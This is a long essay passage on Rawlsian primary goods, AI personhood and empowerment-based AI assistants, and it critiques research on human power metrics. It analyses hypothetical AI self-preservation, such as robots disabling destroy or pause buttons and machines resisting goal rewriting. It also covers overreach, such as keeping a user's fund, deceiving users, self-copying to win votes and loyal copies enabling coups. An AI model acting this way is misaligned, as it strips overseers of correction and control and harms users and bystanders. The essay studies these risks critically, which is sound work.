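Other all-purpose means are harder to divide up like this. Rawls points out that if people's self-respect depended on being richer than others, status would be in fixed supply and "each man's gain is another's loss". He therefore wants citizens to base their self-respect on their equal liberties, which everyone can have. Wealth can also give its owners power over other people. Rawls favours wide ownership of capital, partly to prevent a small group from controlling the economy and, through it, political life.

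In Rawls's society, primary goods are compatible with cooperation partly because institutions limit how far people can use them against each other. Income would be much more rivalrous in a country where people could bribe judges. A primary good has to be something a society can provide to all its citizens on fair terms, whereas at most one of several determined rivals can have absolute power over a shared world. This difference separates the two ideas more clearly than any difference between their lists.

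### What if a machine falls under both ideas?

Rawls wrote about human citizens, but *Artificial Persons* argues that a machine could in principle have the two moral powers, Rawls's conditions for being a person. According to the paper, neither power requires sentience, usually understood as the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. A machine with both powers would therefore be a person even if it felt nothing, and could make claims on others in its own right.

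*Artificial Persons* does not count current AI systems as persons, and does not expect future ones to develop the moral powers on their own. Designers would probably have to build these powers in and make them stable, since Rawls attributes them to people over a complete life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

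One objection is that only beings that can suffer matter morally. The paper replies that we would seriously wrong human beings if we treated them merely as creatures that can suffer, because we also owe respect to their ability to reason and to choose how to live. This shows that a person's moral standing depends on more than sentience. But people can suffer as well as reason, so their case does not show that the ability to reason would be enough for moral standing without sentience.

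The paper's argument that primary goods could benefit such a machine by helping it pursue its ends is too broad if taken alone. Money would benefit the chess robot in the same way, even if it were stolen. An artificial person would differ from the robot because it could recognise other people's claims and limit its own accordingly. On Rawls's view, then, a machine does not acquire a claim to resources just by having a use for them.

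A machine with both moral powers would still have most of the instrumental reasons on Bostrom's list, since its projects would need energy and computing power. So if it sought more computing power, we could not tell from that alone whether it was claiming a fair share or preparing to take over. We would have to look at how it sought the computing power and whether it accepted a refusal. Even then we could be wrong, because a machine with no sense of justice might also accept refusals while it was weak.

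Copying creates another difficulty. Suppose 100 people share a town with one artificial person, and every person has one vote. If the machine makes 149 copies of itself, and each copy counts as a person, the machine and its copies have 150 of the 250 votes. Equal political liberty, which is harmless when each citizen has it once, would let the machine take over the town. *Artificial Persons* tentatively recommends accepting that machines could be persons while rethinking what different kinds of persons would owe each other. It does not propose treating machines exactly like humans, partly because machines and humans differ in their personal identity, in what it takes for them to go on existing, and in their motives for cooperating.

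The hardest case may be a machine that resists having its goals rewritten. Omohundro predicts that a robot that cares only about chess would do this, and there the resistance is simply an obstacle to making the robot safe. In an artificial person, the same behaviour might also be a legitimate objection, since Rawls's citizens want to form and revise their ends for themselves. But the machine could still be dangerous. A state may imprison a dangerous human being without rewriting her values, but a machine that could copy itself or outwit its guards might be much harder to confine. Rewriting its goals might then be the only safe way to control it, and would override its interest in forming and revising its own ends, which Rawls ranks above a person's particular ends.

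## What does an AI do if it is built to increase people's means?

Omohundro and Bostrom expected machines to gather all-purpose means for their own goals. A designer could instead build a machine that gives people more of these means, or makes them better able to achieve whatever ends they have.

### Helping without guessing

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could work out where the person is going and carry them there. Or it could just move the objects, which helps wherever the person is going and lets them walk there themselves.

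Most research on assistants has followed the first approach, in which the machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour. This fails if people don't behave as the machine's model predicts, or if their real goal is not among its candidates. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people may also change their goals or not know what they are.

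The second approach relies on a common intuition. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Wealth, health and liberty are all on Rawls's lists of primary goods, but Salge and colleagues say people want them in order to be prepared.

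In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure this preparedness without mentioning goals at all. They called it empowerment and defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it measures how much information a telephone line, for example, can carry reliably. Here the agent is the sender, the world is the line, and the later state of the world is the message that arrives. In symbols, empowerment is

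max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action or series of actions and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which is how much of our uncertainty about the later state disappears once we learn what the agent did. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, whether or not it would ever choose them that way.

If the stranger on the station platform can take a train to any of eight towns, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which town she chose. If she is locked in the waiting room, it is 0. It is also 0 if she can board any train but the drivers pick their destinations at random, because her choice of train then has no effect on where she ends up. A ticket machine that offers two towns gives her 1 bit if it always works, but only about 0.53 bits if it prints the wrong ticket one time in ten.

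When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. It therefore ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, and has the same problem of counting options that hardly differ as separate options.

### The first assistants

Du and colleagues tested an assistant of this kind on a small grid. A simulated person stood in the centre with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, the person always reached it, in about 2.6 steps. The success rate fell to 55 per cent when neither candidate was correct, and was 50 per cent when every square was a candidate. When the assistant failed, it had put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the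 assistant learned nothing more about where they wanted to go.

An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average. Guessing is therefore quicker when the list of candidates is short and correct, but much less reliable otherwise. Du and colleagues also tried a rough substitute for empowerment with people playing a lunar-landing game. The assistant learned to keep the lander steady, which helped the players land it.

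In 2022, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained agents to increase the number of states that another agent could reach. Myers and colleagues then introduced "effective empowerment", which measures how much influence people's actual choices have, rather than how much they could have. It is easier to estimate, and they used it to train assistants for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average level of success, but the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. The theorems about POWER relied on similar assumptions.

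### Finishing the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong guess. The method, called Empower, trains the assistant to stop sooner:

1. Take a program that somebody has written and cut it at a random point.
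2. Ask a language model how probable the author's next token (a word or part of a word) is, given only the text before the cut. Then ask about the next two tokens together, the next three, and so on.
3. Find the longest continuation whose probability is still above a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, but adding the fourth reduces this to 0.27. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

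The reasoning is that the programmer has little influence over the program while typing predictable text. A choice can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the choice. However, an unpredictable choice isn't always important. A variable's name is hard to predict and affects all the later text that uses it, but few programmers would mind if the assistant chose it.

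Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Eighteen people worked on one of two programming problems with each assistant in turn, without knowing which assistant they were using.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
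| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |

Eleven of the 18 also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but a split like that could easily be due to chance.

In the simulations, a larger language model played the programmer and tried to solve 554 competition problems with an assistant's help. According to the abstract, Empower increased the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant trained to copy a programmer's text. In the detailed results, only one of the six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer had an increase of about that size. Its success rate was 28.2 per cent with Empower and 9.7 per cent with an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens. Across all six pairings, Empower improved on this baseline by 31 to 191 per cent, and on the best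 alternative in each pairing by 10 to 151 per cent.

This is good evidence that a coding assistant should stop when it can't predict what comes next. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as a general aim, because Ellis and colleagues did not measure how many options the programmers had. An assistant that aimed only to avoid wrong guesses would also stop at these points.

### Useless switches

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how badly the original measure can go wrong. A person has three steps to reach one of four goals. The robot can either help the person reach the goals, or block the goals and activate a board of seven unrelated switches.

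With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none of them, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore activate the board, even though the person then can't reach any of the goals. Adding switches would increase the board's advantage in bits.

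Counting only the influence that people actually use would avoid this mistake, since a person who cares about the four goals has no reason to touch the switches. But it would not detect the problem with a lift whose buttons have been rewired so that each one takes passengers to the wrong floor. The passengers' choices determine where the lift goes as reliably as before, but until they learn the new arrangement, nobody gets to the floor they want. In a similar example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, rewiring reduces a person's chance of success from 90 per cent to zero, while the trajectory still carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. To distinguish the rewired lift from a normal one, a measure has to take account of what people are trying to do.

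### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of human power based on goals, which they revise in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their assistant uses a list of goals that people might have and a model of how someone with each goal would behave, including their mistakes. It isn't told which goal a person has, and it doesn't try to guess.

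For each goal on the list, the assistant first estimates C, the chance that the person would reach the goal if they tried. It gives less weight to success that comes later. It then combines these chances into the person's individual power:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person can be sure of reaching any one of k goals and has no chance of reaching any other goal, each of those k goals adds 1 to the sum, so the person has log₂ k bits of power. Two such goals give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits.

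Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Someone with a 1/2 chance of reaching each of four goals has a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and therefore 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who is sure of reaching either of two goals.

The stranger on the platform had chances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with one unit of money, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 with two. If we ignore any delay, the second unit raises her power from about 0.08 bits to 0.73. If she uses a wheelchair and the town is full of steps, she has only 0.08 bits even with two units. The measure therefore reflects the inequality that Sen said an index of primary goods would miss.

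#### Adding up different people

The next step combines the power of everyone the assistant affects. In the simplest version, a person with I bits of power adds a penalty of 2^(−I) to a total that the assistant tries to keep small. The penalty is 1 for someone with no bits, 1/2 for someone with one and 1/4 for someone with two, so an extra bit lowers the total most when it goes to the person with the least power.

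Suppose two people have one bit each, for a total penalty of 1. If the assistant takes away one person's only bit, leaving them no choice, that person's penalty alone is 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. But this protection can fail when there are three people. If each has one bit, the total is 1.5. Taking one person's bit and raising the other two to three bits each reduces the total to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the assistant would do it if it could.

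A stronger aversion to inequality gives more protection. If the penalty is 2^(−2I) instead, gains for as many as three other people cannot make up for one person losing their last bit. As the number in front of I increases, the ranking comes closer to depending only on how much power the least powerful person has in each situation. This resembles Rawls's difference principle, but applied to power instead of primary goods.

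#### Soft maximisation

The assistant then extends this total into the future, giving less weight to later moments and avoiding outcomes that are uneven over time or uncertain. It chooses actions probabilistically, favouring those with higher scores. An action that scores one bit more than another is 2^β times as likely to be chosen, where β controls how hard the assistant maximises. If β is 5, the higher-scoring action is 32 times as likely.

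Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They recommend it because their measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power, and an assistant that maximised the score might sacrifice them. It is only a partial safeguard, since the assistant will still almost always choose an action that scores ten bits more than the alternatives.

In Heitzig and Potham's only simulation, a person stood behind a locked door in a small grid, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without learning which square the person wanted to reach. The grid was so small that the experiment gives little evidence of how the method would work in a city.

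### Menus and confirmations

Most of the evidence about how such an assistant would behave comes from calculations on simple models, one of which concerns how many options to offer. Suppose a person choosing from a menu of k items picks the one they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β now measures how well the person chooses. If β is 2, they succeed 88 per cent of the time with two items, 60 per cent with six and 28 per cent with twenty. Their power is about 0.63 bits with two items, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so the assistant should offer about six. With ζ equal to 2, the best number is roughly e^β − 1. By contrast, an assistant that maximised empowerment would make the menu as long as it could.

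Another calculation concerns orders that can't be undone. If a person makes a mistake one time in ten, an assistant that obeys at once will sometimes do the wrong thing. Asking for confirmation catches most of these mistakes but takes time, and the person may also confirm wrongly. With a small discount for delay, the person's score for getting what they want is 0.89 if the assistant obeys immediately, 0.96 if it asks once and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. It will therefore ask once. (Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper gives two confirmations for the same error rate and discount, but the formula in the 2026 paper supports one.)

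Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to make binding commitments about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. But they predict that it might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help those people reach their goals. It might also sometimes resist being switched off, which raises the separate question of its own power.

### Options that people close on purpose

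Having fewer options makes it easier to choose, but people also give up options because they have already chosen. A woman who takes final vows in a convent has fewer options afterwards, and so does a couple who marry or a man who promises to look after his brother's children. They may not see this as a loss. An assistant that tries to maximise their options seems bound to work against them.

The theory can explain why the assistant should let people make such decisions. Never letting a novice take her vows would not preserve her choice, because she could no longer reach the goal of taking them. Heitzig and Potham use the same argument to predict that the assistant will eventually obey an irreversible order. Some commitments also create new options. A bank will lend money to someone who is bound to repay it, and people who reliably keep their promises can make plans with others that unreliable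 people can't.

These models count a person's power to make a decision in their favour without giving any weight to the fact that they have made it. This causes difficulty once the woman has taken her vows, because the assistant can still increase her power by finding her a way out, perhaps by looking up the rules for dispensation or keeping a train ticket ready. It could do the same for the married couple.

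Perhaps keeping a vow should be on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham usually describe goals as states of the world, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to include goals about a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room. "Stay in the convent for life" would be a goal of this kind. Suppose that, if leaving is possible, the nun has a 1 per cent chance each year of leaving in a weak moment. Her chance of staying for 30 years is then about 0.74, and she could also reach the goal of leaving if she chose to. If leaving is impossible, her chance of staying rises to 1, but her chance of reaching the goal of leaving falls to 0.

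| | Chance of staying | Chance of leaving if she tries | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is possible | 0.74 | 1 | 0.63 bits |
| Leaving is impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The assistant would still keep the exit open, because it gives equal weight to the goal she has and the goal she has renounced.

Rawls would also want the nun to remain free to leave, since he came to think that citizens need the freedom to change their ends. But she can ignore a legal right to leave. An assistant that kept trying to make leaving easier would be more like a relative who suggests it at every visit.

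### Learning what people want after all

The assistant could learn the person's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving each possible goal a weight and changing the weights as evidence comes in. An assistant that never changed the weights would be purely empowering. The faster it learned, the closer it would be to an ordinary assistant that tries to do what people want.

This would deal with the nun's case. If w is the weight on staying and 1 − w the weight on leaving, her score is about 0.55w + (1 − w) when leaving is possible and w when it is not. The two are equal when w is about 0.69. The assistant would help her bind herself if w were higher than that and keep her free to leave if it were lower. For a woman who had lived happily in the convent for twenty years, w would probably be well above 0.69.

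But the more the assistant relies on learned goals, the more likely it is to make the mistakes that empowerment was meant to avoid. In Du and colleagues' grid, a wrong guess could leave a block on top of the goal. Here, a wrong guess could lead the assistant to help a novice take a lifelong vow because she had enjoyed her first month. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, and note that an assistant that had blocked the goal could recover by switching to empowerment, which would lead it to move the block. The assistant could not recover this way after an irreversible vow, so it should need much stronger evidence before helping with one, and should ask the novice herself.

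The assistant also has to be able to unlearn. If after twenty happy years it gives almost no weight to leaving, it may miss signs in the twenty-first year that she has changed her mind. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how quickly the assistant learns and unlearns, but don't say which speeds are right.

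## Is an AI that increases its users' power seeking power by proxy?

An assistant that scores well when people can reach many goals is pursuing power in roughly the sense Hobbes and Turner and colleagues gave the word. But this could mean that it makes its user more powerful, gathers power itself to help the user, or takes power from other people. An assistant could make its user more powerful without gaining anything itself or harming anyone else, so each possibility needs its own evidence.

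### Power for the user

An assistant whose objective is the user's ability to reach many goals seeks power for the user by definition. This alone is no reason for alarm, because one person's power can increase without anything being taken from anyone else. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's grid increased a person's power by unlocking the door, and so does a teacher who teaches a child to read or a surgeon who sets a broken leg.

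More power can still be bad for the person who receives it. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her another option, and so a little more power, but taking it would remove almost all her other options. Suppose she can be sure of reaching any of 100 goals while awake, and the robot discounts each later step by 1 per cent. The robot will then give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because their measure of total power gives extra weight to whoever has the least.

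This caution is about lost options, not wrongdoing. If "dominate my neighbours" is on the list of possible goals, a network of informers adds to the user's power, and only the neighbours' own losses count against the network. Rawls would give the goal itself no weight.

### Power for the AI

Suppose an assistant manages a fund for a baker. If it hands over the money now, she will have 2 bits of power in each of two periods. If it keeps the money and invests it, she will have 1 bit in the first period and 4 in the second.

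| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the fund over now | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Keep it and invest | 1 bit | 4 bits | 5 bits |

An assistant that adds up her bits will keep the fund. If it gives the second period a weight of d, handing the fund over is worth 2 + 2d and keeping it is worth 1 + 4d, so it keeps the fund unless d is below one half. It wants the money only for her sake, but throughout the first period it controls the money and she doesn't.

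The assistant has a reason to keep the fund only if it invests better than the baker. If she could invest just as well, she could choose between 2 bits in each period and 1 bit followed by 4, and she would lose nothing by having the money now. So the more capable an assistant is compared with its user, the more reason it has to hold on to things for the user.

A longer future also gives the assistant more reason to wait. Suppose each period of waiting adds 2 bits to what the baker will have in every period after the handover. If the assistant doesn't discount later periods, it does best to keep the fund for five periods out of ten, or fifty out of a hundred. Rawls's duty to save for later generations ends at some point, but an assistant that only maximises never treats what the baker has as enough.

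Heitzig and Potham's own total gives the assistant less reason to wait, because it penalises power that is uneven over time. In a simple version, the penalty is 1/2 for a period with 1 bit of power, 1/4 for 2 bits and 1/16 for 4 bits. Handing the fund over gives a total penalty of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and keeping it gives 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625, so the assistant hands it over even if it doesn't discount the second period. But if there is a third period like the second, handing it over gives 0.75 and keeping it gives 0.625, so the assistant keeps the fund.

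#### Switches that only the robot can read

Heitzig and Potham call a related effect "inadvertent power seeking". In their example, a robot can open a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls a separate aspect of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot gives her those switches and moves on to the next box, because handing over the others would take time and she couldn't use them. If every box holds ten switches and she can read four labels in each, then after five boxes she has 20 switches and the robot has 30.

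In this version the robot doesn't use its switches unless the next box opens only after someone has flipped the unreadable switches from the last one. In that case, the robot flips them. If some switches could destroy the world, the robot will eventually stop opening boxes, because its choices are partly random and it might flip one of those switches by mistake. The realistic counterpart is an AI that does research for people and shares all its findings, including some that only it can understand.

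#### The destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either one. A working button adds to a person's power, since stopping the robot might be one of her goals. But she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and she loses that help for good if she destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that under most assumptions the robot disables the destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or to depend on it too much.

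Suppose the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot again discounts each step by 1 per cent. The robot will allow pausing as long as it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven. It is much more likely to disable the destroy button. If it expects a 1 per cent chance per step that she will press the button, it disables it even if she could do almost as well alone. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a pause is 1 per cent, it leaves the button working only if she could reach at least 92 of the 100 goals without help.

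Someone who depends heavily on the robot may lose the pause button too. If the chance of each button being pressed is 1 per cent, the robot disables both once she can reach fewer than about 49 goals alone. (The 2025 paper puts this threshold at about one goal, but the formulas in the 2026 paper give 49.)

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged so that it can keep playing chess, this robot resists for the sake of the people who might unplug it.

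The model also leaves out the main reason for having a destroy button. Real people would mostly press it because the robot was doing harm, perhaps harm that the robot had failed to recognize. The model instead treats each press as a random event with a fixed probability, so the robot learns nothing from it. A robot that wrongly believes it is very helpful will overestimate what people would lose without it, so it will have the strongest reason to disable the button when they most need to use it.

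#### Does it matter if people gain too?

Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a robot's power-seeking is bad if people become more powerful as well. They add that the robot refuses to be destroyed, or lets its own power outgrow people's, only when doing so increases total human power.

This is partly right, since most patients don't mind that a surgeon briefly has more power over their bodies than they do. But Heitzig and Potham calculate people's power on the assumption that the robot will follow its plans. The robot's 30 switches don't count against the person with 20, because the robot doesn't plan to use them against her. If somebody steals the robot, or its goals differ slightly from what its designers intended, those 30 switches will matter a great deal.

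The same assumption encourages dependence. An assistant that assumes it will always be available has no reason to teach the baker to keep her own accounts, since she gets the same result if it keeps them for her.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to make the robot plan for its own failure by assuming, at every step, some chance that it will stop working. If the robot discounts the future by 1 per cent per step, they suggest a chance of more than 1 per cent, which makes a breakdown likely within the period that matters in its planning. The robot could also assume some chance of becoming permanently corrupt and then trying to make people as powerless as possible.

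In the baker's case, let c be the chance that the assistant becomes corrupt after the first period. Suppose that a corrupt assistant leaves the baker with 0 bits if it still has the fund, but that she keeps her 2 bits if she already has it. Keeping the fund is worth 1 + 4(1 − c) and handing it over is worth 4, so the assistant hands it over if c is more than 1/4.

This remedy is good in principle, because it gives the assistant a reason to avoid holding power that a corrupt successor could misuse. It should also make the assistant value a working destroy button more, provided its model includes that people are more likely to press the button when something has gone wrong. But one in four is a very high chance of corruption. If the designer set the chance at one in a hundred, the assistant would still keep the fund.

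### Power over other people

Most assistants work among people they don't serve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call these people bystanders in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The paper gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant doesn't have to intend this effect or even know about it.

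Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's empowerment by how much its choices affect where it ends up. They say an assistant disempowers the bystander if this influence is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, which acts at random in their experiments. This measure can detect losses that a list of reachable places would miss. For example, if a bystander ends up in the same room whichever way it tries to go, its choices have no influence, even if someone else could still take it to the other rooms.

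Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment, now and later, while lowering the bystander's. Suppose the assistant takes such actions ten more times than the reference assistant, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently gives the bystander at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on what the assistant does as well as on the layout, since a narrow corridor harms nobody until an assistant blocks it.

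#### The grid experiments

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one on reaching it. The assistant could move boxes out of the user's way. Yang and colleagues trained it in some runs to increase the user's empowerment, and in others to help the user reach a particular goal. They never rewarded or penalised it for its effect on the bystander.

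The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts for each row.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Serving the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

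Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but their figures support this less strongly than they seem to. They count any fall in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50 per cent. Five of the eight figures are between 43 and 61 per cent. These results show that an assistant can easily harm a bystander by accident, but not that it usually does more harm than good.

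In the last row, an assistant that served the user's goal disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout once it could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing removed the noise. The assistant that increased empowerment had less incentive to freeze the bystander, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The choice of reference may also have made this assistant look less harmful, since the reference was an assistant acting at random, which would presumably freeze the bystander quite often.

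Yang and colleagues also examined some of the worst layouts. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, it arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This last case counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, though many people would hesitate to say that an assistant that only failed to help took power from anyone.

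#### Counting the bystander

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 further layouts, in which the user and bystander had to pick up a key before they could enter their goals. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum of both agents' empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest.

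The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user did so less often. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much weight each agent should get. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

The user's loss does not show that the remedy failed. If the user had been doing well partly because the assistant was hindering the bystander, a fair arrangement would have to leave the user somewhat worse off. But because of that loss, people choosing an assistant for themselves may prefer one that ignores everybody else.

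### Would a different objective help?

#### Penalising the AI's own power

In Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, an agent is rewarded for doing its task but penalized for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. The designer can choose these other tasks at random. Turner developed the method to prevent accidents. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer do anything that requires the machine, so the penalty discourages it from breaking the machine even if the designer never told it to avoid doing so. The method made agents behave more cautiously in small grids and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

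The penalty would also discourage the baker's assistant from keeping the fund. Keeping it gives the baker 1 extra bit in total. If it also raises the assistant's own power by 3 bits, a penalty of more than a third of a bit for each of those 3 bits is enough to make the assistant hand the money over.

However, the penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains, so an assistant that already controls a fund would be penalised for giving it away. A designer could penalise only gains, but then the penalty would no longer discourage the assistant from breaking machines. The penalty also measures only changes in the assistant's own abilities. An assistant that blocks a bystander by standing in a doorway can still do everything it could do before, so it isn't penalised.

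An assistant can also have power through its influence over the user. If the baker always follows the assistant's advice, giving her the fund hardly reduces what the assistant can bring about. A penalty on its power would have to include what it can do by persuading her, which is much harder to measure than the money in its account. Turner says the dissertation offers no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

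#### Protecting whoever has least

Heitzig and Potham's total protects bystanders better than a simple sum does, as long as the assistant includes bystanders in the total. Suppose the user and a bystander have 2 bits each, and blocking a corridor would give the user 4 bits and leave the bystander with 1. An assistant that maximises the sum blocks the corridor, because 5 is more than 4. Under their total, the penalty is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 if the corridor stays open and 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625 if the assistant blocks it, so the assistant leaves the corridor open.

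The total does not always favour equal shares. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person's power in bits is the square of their share of a resource, so half the resource gives only a quarter of a bit. With two people, the assistant then does best by giving everything to one of them. Designers could prevent this by making the aversion to inequality about four times as strong. Heitzig and Potham also show that the assistant would split money equally if people used it to buy influence over many separate decisions.

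The total also counts only people, so an AI with far more power than anyone else does not add to the measured inequality. If everyone had 4 bits, an assistant guided by this total would not detect a problem, even if they all depended on the AI for all 4.

#### Preserving power instead of increasing it

Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could use their measure as a limit rather than a target. The assistant would help its user with whatever she wanted, but it could take an action only if expected long-run human power would be at least as great as if human power stayed at today's level forever.

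This removes the assistant's own reason for keeping the fund. If the baker has 1 bit now, handing the money over and investing it both satisfy the limit, so the assistant can do as she asks. A limit also protects bystanders from losses without requiring the assistant to improve their lives.

But sometimes no available action will satisfy the limit, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. After an earthquake, for example, it may be impossible to keep people as powerful as they were the day before. The limit may also protect the AI. Once people rely on its help, their current power includes that help, so allowing someone to destroy the AI could violate the limit.

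#### Doing what the user asks

Perhaps an assistant should do what its user asks without considering power. This works well for the fund, since the baker can ask for her money. The assistant can also finish what it was asked to do, whereas it could never finish increasing someone's power.

The grid experiments show why this isn't enough. Serving the user's goal led to more disempowerment of the bystander than increasing the user's empowerment did in all four conditions, although the difference wasn't significant in the first two. An assistant that closely follows the user's instructions has no reason to leave the bystander alone unless the user tells it to. A difficult request can also bring back the convergent instrumental goals. An AI asked to find a cure for a disease may need to acquire computing power, even though the user didn't ask it to.

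### AI that serves a few

Even if designers solved all these problems, and an AI gave its user exactly the help they asked for without accidentally harming anyone, the user could still ask it to help take power from others. Hobbes counted servants as a form of power, but human servants can refuse. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, many of whom may have doubts.

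Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 0.9 probability of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9^50, or about half of 1 per cent. If 50 copies of one AI do the officers' work instead, and the copies all respond in the same way, the plot goes ahead with a probability of 0.9. Real officers influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a plot can often survive a few refusals. But replacing many people with copies of one system removes a protection that depended on their being different people.

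An AI loyal to its user is therefore more dangerous in this respect than one that sometimes refuses, even if it has no desire for power and correctly understands what the user wants.

Giving everyone an assistant would help, because other people could use theirs to notice a plot and resist it. It would help less if a government or an AI company kept a much more capable system for itself, because its rivals' assistants might not be able to stop it. Hobbes observed that power tends to compound, so a small early advantage could become a large one.

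### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models to maximise anybody's power, and both have published rules that bear on these dangers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful to society as well as to the people it works with. An assistant that followed this instruction would have some reason to consider bystanders, though the instruction, unlike joint empowerment, doesn't give them a numerical weight.

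The constitution also limits Claude's loyalty. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the constitution as saying that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If every copy of Claude followed the rule, their uniformity would work against a plot, because all 50 would refuse to help.

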